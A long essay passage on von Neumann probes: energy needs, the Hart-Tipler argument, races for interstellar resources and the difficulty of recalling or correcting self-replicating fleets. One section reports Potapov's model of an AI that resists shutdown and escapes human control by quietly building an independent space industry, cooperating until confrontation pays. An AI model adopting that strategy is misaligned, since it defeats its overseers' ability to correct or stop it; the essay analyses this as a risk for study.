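| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The first wave is an enormous fleet supplied entirely from home. Copying makes this fleet feasible because self-replicating machines can first build the collectors around the Sun, and then 30 grams of machinery can grow into an industry after it arrives.

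Armstrong and Sandberg chose the replicator's 30-gram mass by comparing it with natural seeds, such as a one-gram acorn that grows into an oak. That mass is conjecture, so they also give figures for a 500-tonne replicator, close to the seed in Freitas's design. The launches would then need as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 940 to 11,400 years, which is still a short time by cosmic standards. But with a fission rocket, a 500-tonne replicator would weigh about 500 million tonnes at launch, and the guns would have to accelerate all of it to half the speed of light.

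Dust is a more immediate problem. At 0.99c, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about one probe in 31 would survive the trip to the farthest galaxies, so they send 40 to each. The number of launches needed for one survivor rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as many dangerous specks would raise it from about 31 to hundreds of trillions. There is also far more dust inside our galaxy than between galaxies, so the probes might have to start from staging points a few thousand parsecs outside it (a parsec is 3.26 light-years).

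### The argument from absence

If one fleet could fill a galaxy so quickly, it is odd that none seems to have reached us. Hart began from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. People often call his argument Fermi's paradox, but Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II* explains that the physicist Enrico Fermi only asked where everybody was, and that Hart concluded that no extraterrestrials exist. Tipler then replaced Hart's colonists with machines. In a 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, Leonard Ornstein noted that this avoided the cost and fragility of human passengers.

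The combined Hart-Tipler argument has five premises:

1. Other technological civilizations have arisen in the galaxy, some of them long before ours.
2. At least some of them could build von Neumann probes.
3. At least one of those launched them and let them spread.
4. The fleet has had time to cross the galaxy.
5. Its probes would still be in the solar system, and we would have noticed them.

Since nobody has found a probe, at least one premise must be false. Hart and Tipler reject the first and conclude that we are probably alone in the galaxy.

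Wiley shows how much depends on the first premise. He multiplies the number of societies that have ever lived in the galaxy by the share that send probes, the number of missions each sends, and the fraction of stars that each mission reaches. He gets between 100 and 100 billion probes in the solar system today, which he calls absurd. Even his low estimate assumes 100,000 societies, counting colonies. With only one society, the same calculation gives a thousandth of a probe, and nobody knows which number of societies is closer to the truth.

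Hart defended the second premise only for spaceflight. He calculated that a fusion ship travelling at 0.1c would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to speed up and stop. Freitas's detailed design needs about 18 times, so Hart's estimate was only moderately optimistic. Tipler's version also depends on whether complete closure is possible, because his machines, unlike Hart's colonists, can't reproduce without a factory that copies itself.

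Hart's case for the fourth premise uses the galaxy's age, about ten billion years. If a fleet takes up to two million years to arrive, it could still be on its way only if its makers started within the last two million years. That is one five-thousandth of the galaxy's history, and Hart thought the coincidence too great to believe. If arrival takes up to 11 million years, the window is about one nine-hundredth of that history, and his reasoning still works. With slower probes that take up to 300 million years, the window is one thirty-third, so a late start is no longer very surprising and the argument is considerably weaker, though not defeated.

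### From one galaxy to the universe

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the argument to other galaxies with a deliberately simple model. Its three parameters are how often a self-spreading wave of technology starts in a galaxy, how fast the wave moves, and the earliest date one can start. The wave could be von Neumann probes or anything else that spreads by itself and leaves a region without observers like us.

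Let X be the average number of waves that have had time to reach a given galaxy, counting any it launched itself. If launches happen at random, the share of galaxies that at least one wave has reached is:

f = 1 − e^(−X)

When a tenfold increase in launches raises X from 0.69 to 6.9, the universe goes from half full to 99.9 per cent full.

Kipping's main case allows launches from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, since Earth took about that long to produce us. With waves moving at 0.1c, half the universe is full by now if about one galaxy in a million has ever launched a wave. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. The volume a wave fills rises with the cube of its speed, so waves ten times faster need only about a thousandth as many launches. If no wave could start until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows for the age of the oldest known rocky planets, filling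 half the universe at 0.1c takes launches from one galaxy in 240,000.

The waves have to cross the gaps between galaxies, which are roughly 15 million light-years apart at the density Kipping assumes. A probe travelling at 0.1c would have to still work after a flight of the order of 100 million years. In the fast case the flight is shorter, but the probe faces the dust hazard Armstrong and Sandberg describe. The model shows how few launches would be enough if such voyages are possible, but it doesn't show that they are.

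Kipping adds a caveat about observer selection. If a wave leaves no observers behind it, observers can only find themselves in places no wave has reached. This would be true even if waves had filled 99.9 per cent of the universe, since an infinite universe would still contain inhabited pockets that no wave had reached. So our existence alone is very weak evidence of how full the universe is.

Some philosophers instead give more weight to possible universes that contain more observers, a rule known as the self-indication assumption. Kipping supposes that civilizations arise at a rate proportional to that of galaxies launching waves. A universe with few launches then has few civilizations, but many launches leave little room for them. The number of observers is greatest when 63 per cent of the universe is full. This result depends on a rule that philosophers still dispute, and Kipping acknowledges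 that there is no settled theory of such reasoning.

Looking at other galaxies avoids part of this difficulty, because we could still be alive to see a wave that hadn't reached us. Light from a wave that started 100 million light-years away reaches us after 100 million years. A wave travelling at 0.1c arrives 900 million years after that light, so observers would have plenty of time to notice it. Ivliev cites the G-HAT survey, which searched data from the infrared telescope WISE for galaxies whose inhabitants had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. It found no obvious cases. This is good evidence against slow, wasteful fleets nearby, but it is little evidence against fleets that use little energy or waves close to the speed of light, which arrive soon after their own light.

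### Gaps, refusals and hazards

One reply to the argument is that a fleet might spread through the galaxy unevenly. Geoffrey Landis proposed in 1998 that settlement spreads by percolation, like water through porous rock. In his model, some colonies send out further expeditions and others never do. If too few do, expansion eventually stops. Even if enough do for it to continue, large regions can remain empty behind the front, and the Sun might be in one of them.

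Barlow thinks this is a poor model for probes. Each of his launch sites sends out more than the handful of expeditions such models assume, and the probes share data on which stars remain unvisited, so later probes can go to those stars. Kipping adds that settlers may pass over planets they find uncomfortable, whereas a machine that needs only rock and energy can be less selective.

Stars also move. Those near the Sun typically drift relative to one another at tens of kilometres per second, or about 100 light-years every million years. This drift would gradually mix empty regions with occupied ones, bringing new stars within reach of any working probes. Percolation could explain why we see nothing if most probes stop copying for good, but such a fleet has an R close to or below 1.

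Another reply is that civilizations choose not to build such machines, perhaps for the reason Sagan and Newman gave. Hart objected that any such explanation must hold for every civilization throughout its history. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) attributes a similar point, that a single builder is enough, to the scientist and novelist David Brin. Armstrong and Sandberg list several possible reasons for building them. A minority might want to expand or escape, the minority's rulers might send probes ahead to stop it, and a cautious civilization might spread out to survive a disaster or keep a rival from getting there first.

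How well refusal explains the silence depends on how many civilizations there are. Suppose each has a 99 per cent chance of never launching a fleet and they decide independently. With ten civilizations, the chance that all of them refuse is 90 per cent. With a thousand, it is about one in 23,000. Refusal can therefore easily explain the silence if civilizations are rare, but if they are common, the explanation requires a reason that persuades nearly all of them. The danger of losing control might be such a reason, since every potential builder would face it. The lack of profit might be another. One reader of the Centauri Dreams article asked what return the makers would get on a one-way probe, and it is hard to see any from a mine thousands of light-years away.

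Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, proposes that repeated hazards are enough to explain the empty sky. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of scientists with n published papers falls roughly as 1/n². Peacock suggests that survival follows a similar rule, so only a small share of species get through many threats such as asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and wars. He thinks the same would probably hold for von Neumann probes. They might multiply exponentially at first, but their long-term survival would follow a power law like Lotka's, which would limit how far they spread.

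Peacock's rule works better for civilizations than for fleets. With Lotka's own numbers, about 0.6 per cent of candidates would survive 100 or more threats, which makes the filter surprisingly weak. If each threat killed half of those that faced it, fewer than one in 10³⁰ would survive 100. A replicating fleet also replaces its losses, so ordinary hazards stop it only if they bring R below 1. A nearby exploding star might destroy the probes in a few systems but not those 1,000 light-years away. Peacock presents the rule as a rough approximation that needs more study and accepts that some probes might still spread widely.

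Fleets that eventually wear out everywhere would make a better explanation. Barlow calculated how long fleets would have to last to leave few gaps. Let civilizations that launch probes arise in the galaxy every T years on average, and let each civilization or its probes remain active for L years. With fronts moving at 0.01c, a typical place lies inside at least one fleet's region when:

L³ / T ≥ 10¹⁴

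If a new civilization starts every 10,000 years, each one's fleet must last about a million years for fleets to occupy much of the galaxy at any given time. If fleets last only 100,000 years, a new civilization must start every ten years. Short-lived fleets could therefore be fairly common and still leave most of the galaxy empty. They would leave abandoned equipment behind, however, so this explanation for the empty sky also depends on whether we would recognize that equipment.

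### Quiet fleets and traces nearby

Ivliev argues that a successful fleet might be hard to see. He expects a civilization with advanced AI and automated industry beyond its own planet to want backups of its knowledge and living things at other stars, because they would protect against disaster and take few resources. Accelerating a 10 kg probe to 0.01c takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which the world's power stations now produce in less than 20 seconds. But that figure excludes the energy needed for braking, and a 10 kg probe has less than 1/40,000 the mass of the seed in Freitas's design.

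These probes would use little power, sleep for long periods and keep away from living planets, so the absence of galactic empires would not be evidence that nobody has expanded. Ivliev still doesn't think the galaxy is full of hidden probes, because he would expect at least a few traces nearby if old civilizations had been sending them for billions of years. He considers Hart's answer the simplest explanation for the lack of probes, namely that no civilization reached the necessary stage early enough and close enough to reach us.

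A mining fleet is harder to hide than a fleet of archives, because extracting more material changes its surroundings more and gives off more heat. But a single factory could escape notice. Freitas's finished factory uses only about 1 per cent as much power as the sunlight falling on a moon 100 km across at Jupiter's distance. Its pits would be tens of kilometres across, but many small moons of the giant planets look like points of light even in good telescopes. So although we can be fairly confident that nobody is dismantling planets in the solar system, we can be much less sure that nobody has ever dug a mine here.

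Ellery argued in 2025 that traces of asteroid mining would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes, because collisions also break asteroids apart and heat inside the larger ones separated metal from rock. He suggests looking on the Moon instead, since he thinks it would make the best manufacturing base. A probe that ran reactors on lunar thorium would have turned some of it into lighter elements, including neodymium and barium. An unusual ratio of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 or barium-137 might be evidence of an ancient reactor.

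The isotope test would be a good one if anyone knew where to sample. By Ellery's figures, a thousand years of work by one factory module would leave only 2.5 tonnes of reactor waste somewhere on the Moon, whose surface is nearly as large as Africa and Australia together. He also suggests that a probe might have left a gift, perhaps a universal constructor, in return for the resources it took, and buried it on the Moon where only a technologically advanced civilization could find it. This is much more speculative than the isotope test, because it assumes that the visitors foresaw us and thought they owed us something for the resources.

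## What replication does to competition for resources

A fleet that can reach thousands of stars will attract rivals only if the material there is worth having, and hardly any of it is worth bringing home.

### What a distant mine is for

An object's kinetic energy is ½mv², so one kilogram moving at 0.1c (30,000 km a second) carries 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, about as much as the world's power stations generate in two minutes. Sending home a million tonnes of steel at that speed would take about 4,000 years of the world's present electricity output, while the world's steelworks make that much steel in about five hours. The energy figure leaves out engine losses and the energy needed to stop the cargo on arrival.

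| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Time to travel five light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 125 million kWh | 50 years |
| 0.01c | 1.25 million kWh | 500 years |
| 0.001c | 12,500 kWh | 5,000 years |
| 0.00006c (Voyager) | 45 kWh | 80,000 years |

Sending a kilogram home at Voyager's speed takes only about three times the energy of smelting a kilogram of aluminium, but the trip lasts 80,000 years, too long for any customer to wait. The home system also contains the same elements. The energy that brings one kilogram home at 0.1c could instead lift about 50,000 tonnes of rock off the surface of Mercury. Even fusion fuel isn't worth shipping, because a kilogram of deuterium and helium-3 releases about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, less than it takes to send that kilogram home at 0.1c.

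Energy could travel as light instead. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, points out in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) that a beam loses very little energy crossing nearly empty space if the transmitter is wide enough. An array 1,000 km across could focus infrared light from five light-years away onto a spot a little over 100 km wide. But the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a civilization's energy use would have to grow enormously before it needed to import any.

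A mine at another star has to be useful where it is. Its factory could turn metal into habitats, solar collectors or more probes. It could also run computers on local starlight and radio the results home. The factory's makers might value the site mainly because holding it keeps others out.

Some makers might want to hold material without using it yet. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) argues that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in the far future, because computers will need much less energy once the universe is colder. Using the resources too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰. Ivliev notes that critics dispute this on thermodynamic grounds. If the argument is right, a patient civilization would want to claim star systems early and then leave them mostly alone.

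There is very little reason to send out a fleet that harvests resources for people at home. In 2022, Gregory Matloff, a physicist at the New York City College of Technology, published a list of possible motives for sending von Neumann probes. According to Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?*, they include leaving a message that outlasts the makers, watching or destroying possible threats, planting simple life on sterile worlds and raising human settlers from fertilized eggs. None of the motives on the list involves sending resources home. The most likely senders are makers who want something to exist elsewhere, or who fear what a rival would do with the same sites.

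### What a head start is worth

Inside one planetary system, a self-replicating industry that starts first can gain a large advantage over later ones. If two industries start from equal seeds and both double every year, the one that starts ten years earlier is always 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times larger. If they draw on the same ore, the larger industry will have used about 99.9 per cent of it by the time it runs out. The advantage is much smaller when growth is slower. With a doubling time of two and a half years, a ten-year head start makes the earlier industry 16 times larger, and at the 52-year doubling time of Freitas's REPRO design, it makes it only 14 per cent larger.

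A follower can catch up by growing faster, but it may not have time. Suppose both industries start from 100 tonnes, and the follower starts ten years late but doubles every 0.9 years instead of every year. It would draw level 90 years after it started, when each industry would need tens of thousands of times the Sun's mass, far more than the solar system contains. The leader would use up the whole asteroid belt about 54 years after it started, so the follower would have to double about every 0.8 years to draw level before the belt was used up.

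*How to make the future better* applies this to politics on Earth, arguing that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking unowned resources in the solar system. Readers discussing *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thought that the first to build a swarm of solar collectors would have a good chance of a decisive advantage, but asked whether space adds anything to the lead that faster growth on Earth would already give. It probably does, because the leader can take the best sites in space before a follower owns any. On Earth, a follower already owns land and can often buy the leader's machines or hire its engineers.

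Between stars, a head start gives a fleet a fixed lead in distance, whereas inside a system the lead multiplies. If two fleets both expand at 0.009c, the one that starts 1,000 years earlier stays nine light-years ahead. Ten thousand years after it starts, the volume it could have reached is 37 per cent larger than its rival's, but after 100,000 years it is only 3 per cent larger.

The importance of those nine light-years depends on where the rivals start. If they start 1,000 light-years apart, the fronts meet about five light-years beyond the midpoint, so the earlier fleet gains very little. It would need a head start of about 110,000 years to shut its rival out completely. If both fleets leave from the same star, the earlier one reaches every site first. Even a ten-year lead could then be decisive, because an industry that doubles every year will be a thousand times larger than the rival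 seed by the time that seed lands. With REPRO's slow growth, the two would be nearly equal in size and the site could still be contested.

A faster front matters more than an early start. A front that moves 10 per cent faster makes up a 1,000-year delay after 11,000 years, about 100 light-years from home, and then pulls ahead.

### The case for a race

The argument for a race starts from the limited supply of good sites. If the first arrival can keep a site, a party that holds back doesn't save the resources for later, because someone else takes them.

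Suppose two parties could share a group of sites worth 100 units, and racing for them costs each party 20 units in fuel and probes. Each gets 50 if both hold back and share the sites, or 30 if both race and split them. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets nothing. Each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would get more by agreeing to share. The result depends on these numbers, and a party that places no value on distant sites has no reason to race for them.

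In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list races to grab resources in space among the challenges. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technical progress into about ten years. At that pace, a party one year behind would be ten years behind by today's standards, and governments would have little time to agree on who owns what. They therefore want work on a legal framework for property claims in space to begin now.

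Replication lets a small party claim as much as a rich one if its first few probes arrive sooner. With supplied fleets, each party can claim only as many sites as its shipyards have craft to send, so a large gap in wealth produces a similar gap in claims. Replication also makes the race harder to stop by mutual agreement, since the fleets keep spreading after their funding ends.

Wealth still helps at the start. Sandberg considers two groups that leave the same place at the same time and can turn matter into energy with perfect efficiency. The richer group can send equally heavy probes to the same targets and use its extra energy to make them faster, so it reaches every target first. The poorer group might concentrate its energy on a few targets, but the richer group can do the same if it finds out. This gives the poorer group a reason to launch early and in secret.

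The poorer group can also win by first collecting resources nearby. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group flies straight to a target 200 light-years away at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 0.55c, so a direct flight would take it 361 years. If it spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources around home before it launches, it arrives first, in as little as 214 years. This assumes it can use the resources immediately. If putting them to use took another 40 years, which is Sandberg's estimate from earlier work, it would arrive after about 254 years and lose. The delay would matter much less over longer distances. The richer group could also avoid the problem by claiming the nearby resources itself.

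### Selection at the front

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argues that a race could develop even if nobody wanted one. He models colonists who send out "seeds", meaning whole craft. Each seed lands at an "oasis" such as a star, grows a colony and sends out more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. Hanson assumes that colonies differ in what they want, or can change, and that nobody can force them all to behave alike.

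A colony's success depends on how many seeds it launches and what share of them survive. Suppose each colony waits long enough to launch ten seeds, of which five succeed. Some colonies might launch much earlier and have only two successes each. Their descendants would be fewer in each generation but would reach new oases first and find them empty. A later group that launched even sooner could then overtake them, and this can continue until each colony at the leading edge has, on average, one successful descendant. Colonies that launched any sooner would average less than one, and their lines would die out.

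Selection for speed drives R at the leading edge down to exactly 1, so the fastest probes are always close to extinction. Those behind them have more descendants each, but these descendants fall steadily further back.

Colonies at the edge spend nearly everything they grow on getting to the next oasis. Hanson gives an extreme example in which almost every seed dies in flight. Halving the hazard per light-year raises a seed's chance of survival to the square root of what it was, from one in a trillion to one in a million. Each improved seed is then a million times as likely to survive, so colonists would put up to a million times as many resources into it.

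Hanson's model also predicts that the race leaves most resources unused. Few colonists stay far behind the front, and those who do are hurrying to catch up, so they don't start slow mining projects. A region that the front crossed long ago could therefore contain untouched systems like ours. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because a colony that stopped chasing the front would find plenty of free material and no competitors. Such colonies should multiply behind the front and use what the others left.

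The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) examines how much selection would favour pure expansion. In its example, two civilizations are neighbours. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with happy people, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts have a large advantage, they get nearly all the resources.

Sandberg's calculations suggest that the advantage is small. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can travel, so beyond a certain point extra energy gains nothing. A civilization also gains energy quickly as it expands, because the material within reach grows with the cube of the distance. To give each probe a hundred million times as much energy, it needs a region only 464 times as wide. The Eudaimonians could therefore match the Locusts' speed with a small part of what they own and keep the rest for people.

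Hanson and Sandberg reach different answers partly because they assume different kinds of journey. Crossing the galaxy in 10-light-year hops takes about 10,000 generations, which gives selection plenty of time. Armstrong and Sandberg's intergalactic scheme fills each new galaxy in two or three generations. Selection also needs inherited differences. If every probe copied its plans exactly, no faster strain could arise within a fleet, and competition would occur only between fleets with different makers.

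Agreements might stop the race, but someone would have to enforce them. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that whether our descendants use space greedily or with restraint depends on how strongly they coordinate. Living things coordinate this strongly only on a small scale, within a body or a tribe. Hanson wrote in a 1998 mailing-list post that the effort needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of an agreed front rises roughly exponentially with their lead, if the front is already moving nearly as fast as possible. Enforcement is easiest before anyone leaves, when all the parties are still in one star system.

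### Whether the first arrival can hold a site

Every version of the race depends on the first arrival keeping what it takes. Sandberg assumes that it can, because an owner about to lose a site could destroy its resources, and the attacker would gain nothing from a large effort. That threat is believable if the owner can convert matter into energy, as Sandberg supposes. It is much weaker if the owner has only ordinary mining machines, which could destroy a refinery but not much of a moon's ore.

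In Millidge's analysis of war between neighbouring galaxies, the defender has a large advantage. Laser beams arrive without warning, but they can hit only targets whose movements are easy to predict, because light takes about five million years to make the round trip. Projectiles can steer towards a moving target, but a defender can make them miss with a small push, which takes far less energy than launching them. Invading ships must slow down, so their exhaust points at the defender and reveals them. They must then build an industry where the defender already has one.

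An attacker with a seed like REPRO's would land 443 tonnes of equipment at a site where the owner might already have built up 346,000 tonnes through replication. The attacker would also be years or decades from any help.

Millidge thinks defenders have only a slight advantage between neighbouring stars, because attackers have much more recent information than they would over longer distances. An attacker five light-years away sees a target as it was five years ago, and a beam needs five more years to reach it. If the target changed its speed by one metre per second just after the attacker's view of it, it could be some 300,000 km from where the attacker aimed. A habitat in open space could easily change its speed by that much, but a mine has to stay with its ore, on a moon or asteroid whose orbit an attacker can calculate. Millidge's advice to spread out and keep moving is therefore of little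 use to a mine.

A craft that doesn't slow down is also a powerful weapon. At 0.1c, each kilogram hits with the energy of about 100 kilotons of TNT, several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A mining site therefore seems fairly easy to wreck but hard to capture. This discourages a rival who wants the ore, but not one who mainly wants to keep it from others.

If owners can hold their sites, the first division of the stars may last. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that the initial owners could keep their systems indefinitely, and that even after trade and gifts the distribution would depend heavily on who started with what. Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours calls the settlement phase a "cosmic land grab" that might take a few million years. Strong defence therefore makes later wars less likely, but it also makes early claims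 more valuable, which gives claimants a reason to race for them.

The makers would also be too far away to govern all these sites, so it would be odd to call the sites their property. Sandberg notes that the ability to enforce any agreement disappears over large distances. The winner of a race may end up with a region full of independent colonies that share little with it except the origin of their machines, and the colonies' descendants could become its rivals.

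New rivals could also appear at an empty site while a fleet is on its way. A fleet moving at 0.009c takes over 100,000 years to cover 1,000 light-years, and people went from stone tools to spacecraft in less time than that. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) cites the short time in which a hostile civilization can arise, compared with the time needed to cross the galaxy, as a reason to take seriously the "dark forest" idea that civilizations hide or strike first because they can't tell who will become dangerous.

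### Reasons to wait or stay at home

Launching first is a mistake if a later craft will overtake. Sandberg gives a simple condition. Let L be the distance, v₁ the speed available now and v₂ the speed available after a delay of d years. Waiting pays when:

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

For a target 100 light-years away, raising the speed from 0.1c to 0.11c saves 91 years, so a delay of up to 91 years is worthwhile. For a target five light-years away, the limit is about four and a half years.

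On a journey of many hops, a faster factory would save more time than a faster engine, but the makers needn't delay the launch to develop one, since they can radio better plans to the probes later. Waiting makes most sense for things a radio message can't change, such as the first ship's engine.

In Hanson's model, colonists also have a reason to delay. When the danger per light-year is constant, those at the leading edge don't launch until growth at their oasis begins to slow. While growth is still speeding up, a short extra stay gives them enough extra to launch with to make up for the lost time. If the first colonists from Earth did the same, they would not leave in large numbers until the solar system's economic growth had begun to slow.

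Some civilizations might prefer not to expand at all. Ivliev discusses the astronomer Sergey Popov's argument that civilizations will leave more and more of their large decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would reject spreading through the galaxy if the main motives were prestige and romance. Ivliev also reports Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum's argument that civilizations that grow too fast may exhaust themselves and collapse, so the survivors are those that expand slowly or stay put.

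Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on the goal. He argues that sending a backup to another star is worthwhile when pV > c, where V is the value a civilization places on its own survival, p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy it if it had no backup, and c is the cost of the backup. If probes are cheap, even a low risk is enough to justify a backup.

This is a good reply to Popov, but it supports only a little expansion. A civilization that wants a few safe copies of its libraries at other stars doesn't need to mine every system it can reach. Ivliev also measures p over a billion years, and people who care mainly about the next few centuries would give such a risk almost no weight. Slow expansion would also satisfy Haqq-Misra and Baum, but a cautious civilization could still lose most of the good sites to a reckless one that hadn't collapsed yet.

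### An AI system with an industry of its own

AI systems could compete for resources in space alongside governments and companies. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026), who works at the SingularityNET Foundation, proposes that an advanced AI system that wants to escape human control could cooperate with people while it helps to build a machine industry in space, and gradually stop depending on them. Many arguments about such systems assume instead that the AI would have to seize power on Earth.

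He starts from a model by Saklakov in which people may shut the AI down. Let r be what the AI gains each year from operating, p the yearly chance of a shutdown, C the cost of a confrontation that removes this danger for good, and γ the weight it gives to next year compared with this one. With these ingredients, the advantage of confrontation over cooperation can be written as:

Δ = r/(1 − γ) − C − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

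The first term is the value of operating with no risk of shutdown, and the last is the value of continuing to operate under human control. When Δ is negative, peaceful coexistence can be stable. When Δ isn't negative, people have a reason to shut the AI down first, which gives the AI more reason to resist.

Potapov argues that an industry in space changes these quantities over time. At first the AI depends on Earth for chips, precision tools and spare parts, so a conflict would harm it greatly. As more of its industry moves away from Earth, people have less power to shut it down, and p falls. For example, if r is 1, γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, removing the risk of shutdown is worth about 50 years of operation. If p falls to 0.1 per cent, that drops to about nine years, so the AI has much less to gain from a fight.

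But independence also lowers C. Suppose the AI would lose 60 years of operation in a confrontation while it still needs parts from Earth, but only five once it doesn't. Then Δ is about −10 at the start and about +4 later, so cooperation ends just when people have lost most of their influence. Potapov recognizes this problem and answers that the AI would by then have fewer reasons for conflict, since it would no longer need Earth's resources or have to guard against being switched off. He doesn't claim that it would be benevolent, or that the approach solves the problem of giving AI systems the right goals.

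The Sun's light and the asteroids are finite, and an industry that doubled every year would reach those limits within a human lifetime. People who also wanted to use these resources would then face a competitor with an enormous head start. There is more room between stars, but a replicating fleet controlled by an AI could claim the nearest sites first.

People might have the most influence while the industry still needs imported parts, because the supply of those parts limits how fast it can grow. Potapov suggests using this period to improve oversight and making continued access to critical supplies depend on the AI's conduct. But neither side can easily prove its intentions. People can't guarantee they will keep cooperating, and if they expect the AI to turn on them once it can make its own chips, they have a strong reason to cut off supplies before it learns how.

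## How the makers can lose control

People can stop an industry near Earth by withholding its chips, as long as it still needs them. A von Neumann probe needs nothing from home, so its makers can control it only through the rules they build into it before launch and the radio messages they send afterwards. Messages can arrive too late or miss some of the machines. The rules can be wrong from the start, change through copying errors, or be displaced by rules that produce more copies.

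### Recalling a fleet

If something goes wrong at a factory 100 light-years away, the makers learn of it after 100 years, and their order to stop arrives 100 years after that. With the 52-year doubling time of Freitas's REPRO design, the factory would grow to about 14 times its size in those 200 years. With a doubling time of one year, it would run out of material long before the order arrived.

The front of an expanding fleet is easier to catch, because radio is faster than any probe. Suppose the makers send a recall T years after launch, and the front moves at speed v. The signal reaches the front t years after launch, when both have covered the same distance:

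c(t − T) = vt, which gives t = T / (1 − v/c)

If the recall is sent at time T after launch, it reaches a front moving at 0.1c when 1.11T has passed since launch, and one moving at 0.99c when 100T has passed. The table gives the results for a recall sent 1,000 years after launch.

| Speed of the front | Recall reaches the front | Distance from home by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009c | 1,009 years after launch | 9 light-years |
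| 0.1c | 1,111 years after launch | 111 light-years |
| 0.5c | 2,000 years after launch | 1,000 light-years |
| 0.99c | 100,000 years after launch | 99,000 light-years |

A mining fleet that spends 1,000 years building at each stop moves at about the speed in the top row, so a recall signal would overtake it almost at once. The bottom row shows the speed of the fastest intergalactic probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme. If the makers recalled those probes 1,000 years after launch, the signal would take 99,000 years to reach them, and confirmation would take another 99,000 years to return.

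For a slow fleet, most of the delay comes from finding out that something is wrong. If a fault starts D light-years from home, the order to stop arrives 2D years later at the earliest. At 0.009c, faulty machines that began 1,000 light-years away could have spread 18 light-years by then, through a region with about 90 stars by Barlow's count. If they began 10,000 light-years away, they could have reached nearly 90,000 stars. If the fault also stopped the machines from reporting home, the makers might take much longer to notice it.

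Darling's encyclopaedia presents the ability to receive improved plans by radio as a great advantage of von Neumann probes. Such plans can take a few centuries to arrive and still be useful, but an order to stop dismantling a moon is much less useful if the probes have already finished.

A recall also has to work on every machine. Suppose each machine has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to respond, perhaps because its receiver is broken or its copy of the code that recognizes the order is damaged. The chance that every machine responds is 99.9 per cent in a fleet of 1,000, but only about 37 per cent in a fleet of a million. If the fleet has a probe at each of the galaxy's 400 billion stars, about 400,000 of them will keep operating. A recall is therefore most reliable while the fleet is small, but at that stage the makers have had little time to discover a reason for one.

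If R is above 1, the surviving machines restore the fleet. Twenty doublings multiply their number by 2²⁰, or just over a million. Growth may be easier than before the recall, because the machines that shut down leave behind empty sites and refined metal.

Twenty doublings at 1,100 years per generation would take 22,000 years, but travel makes the recovery slower. Each survivor has to refill a region of about a million stars, roughly 400 light-years in radius, and covering that distance at 0.009c takes about 45,000 years.

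Whether a second recall would work depends on why the surviving machines did not respond to the first. A machine with a broken receiver can build copies with working ones, and those copies would respond. But if the fault is in the plans, every descendant inherits it, and the makers can no longer recall any of the fleet that the survivors rebuild. Antibiotics can cause the same problem by killing nearly all the bacteria in a patient and leaving the resistant ones to multiply.

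### A wrong rule, copied perfectly

Suppose the makers tell their probes to leave inhabited systems alone, and define an inhabited system as one that gives off radio signals. A probe working as designed could then mine a moon that has microbes under its ice, and so could all its descendants.

If a probe's definition of "inhabited" is wrong, more accurate copying makes the mistake last longer. Error correction compares each copy with the original plans and removes any difference, so it preserves wrong rules too. It would even undo a chance mutation that improved the definition. Backup computers don't help, because three computers with the same rule will all misclassify an inhabited moon as uninhabited.

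A design mistake is present in every machine from the first day, whereas a mutation starts in one. Testing might not reveal it. If the makers tried the probe at 10,000 varied sites without a failure, they could be 95 per cent confident that it fails at fewer than about three sites in 10,000. But a failure rate just under that limit would still mean about 120 million failures across the galaxy. Real tests would be less informative, because the makers would probably run them all in one planetary system.

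Simple controllers are easier to test. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben (2019) would control a self-replicating machine on the Moon by training its neural networks in advance and then fixing the weights, the numbers that set how strongly the artificial neurons affect one another. The machine couldn't learn on site, so its behaviour would stay known. A two-neuron circuit of this kind has steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. But Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that each printed circuit comes out slightly different, so something has to adjust its weights after manufacture, and a machine that can adjust its own weights may be able to learn.

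A probe at another star needs a far more capable controller. It might have to choose between moons that don't match any in its plans, or decide whether an odd structure is a mineral deposit or a building. The makers can't write a rule for every case, so they have to rely on the probe's judgement. In his 2025 paper, Ellery says that a self-replicating probe needs sufficiently capable AI to function, but that its makers must limit the AI's wider capacity for harm. He favours systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols tied to what the sensors detect, rather than today's language models. Explicit symbols might make the probe's rules easier to read, which would help the makers find mistakes, although they would still miss any they didn't think to look for.

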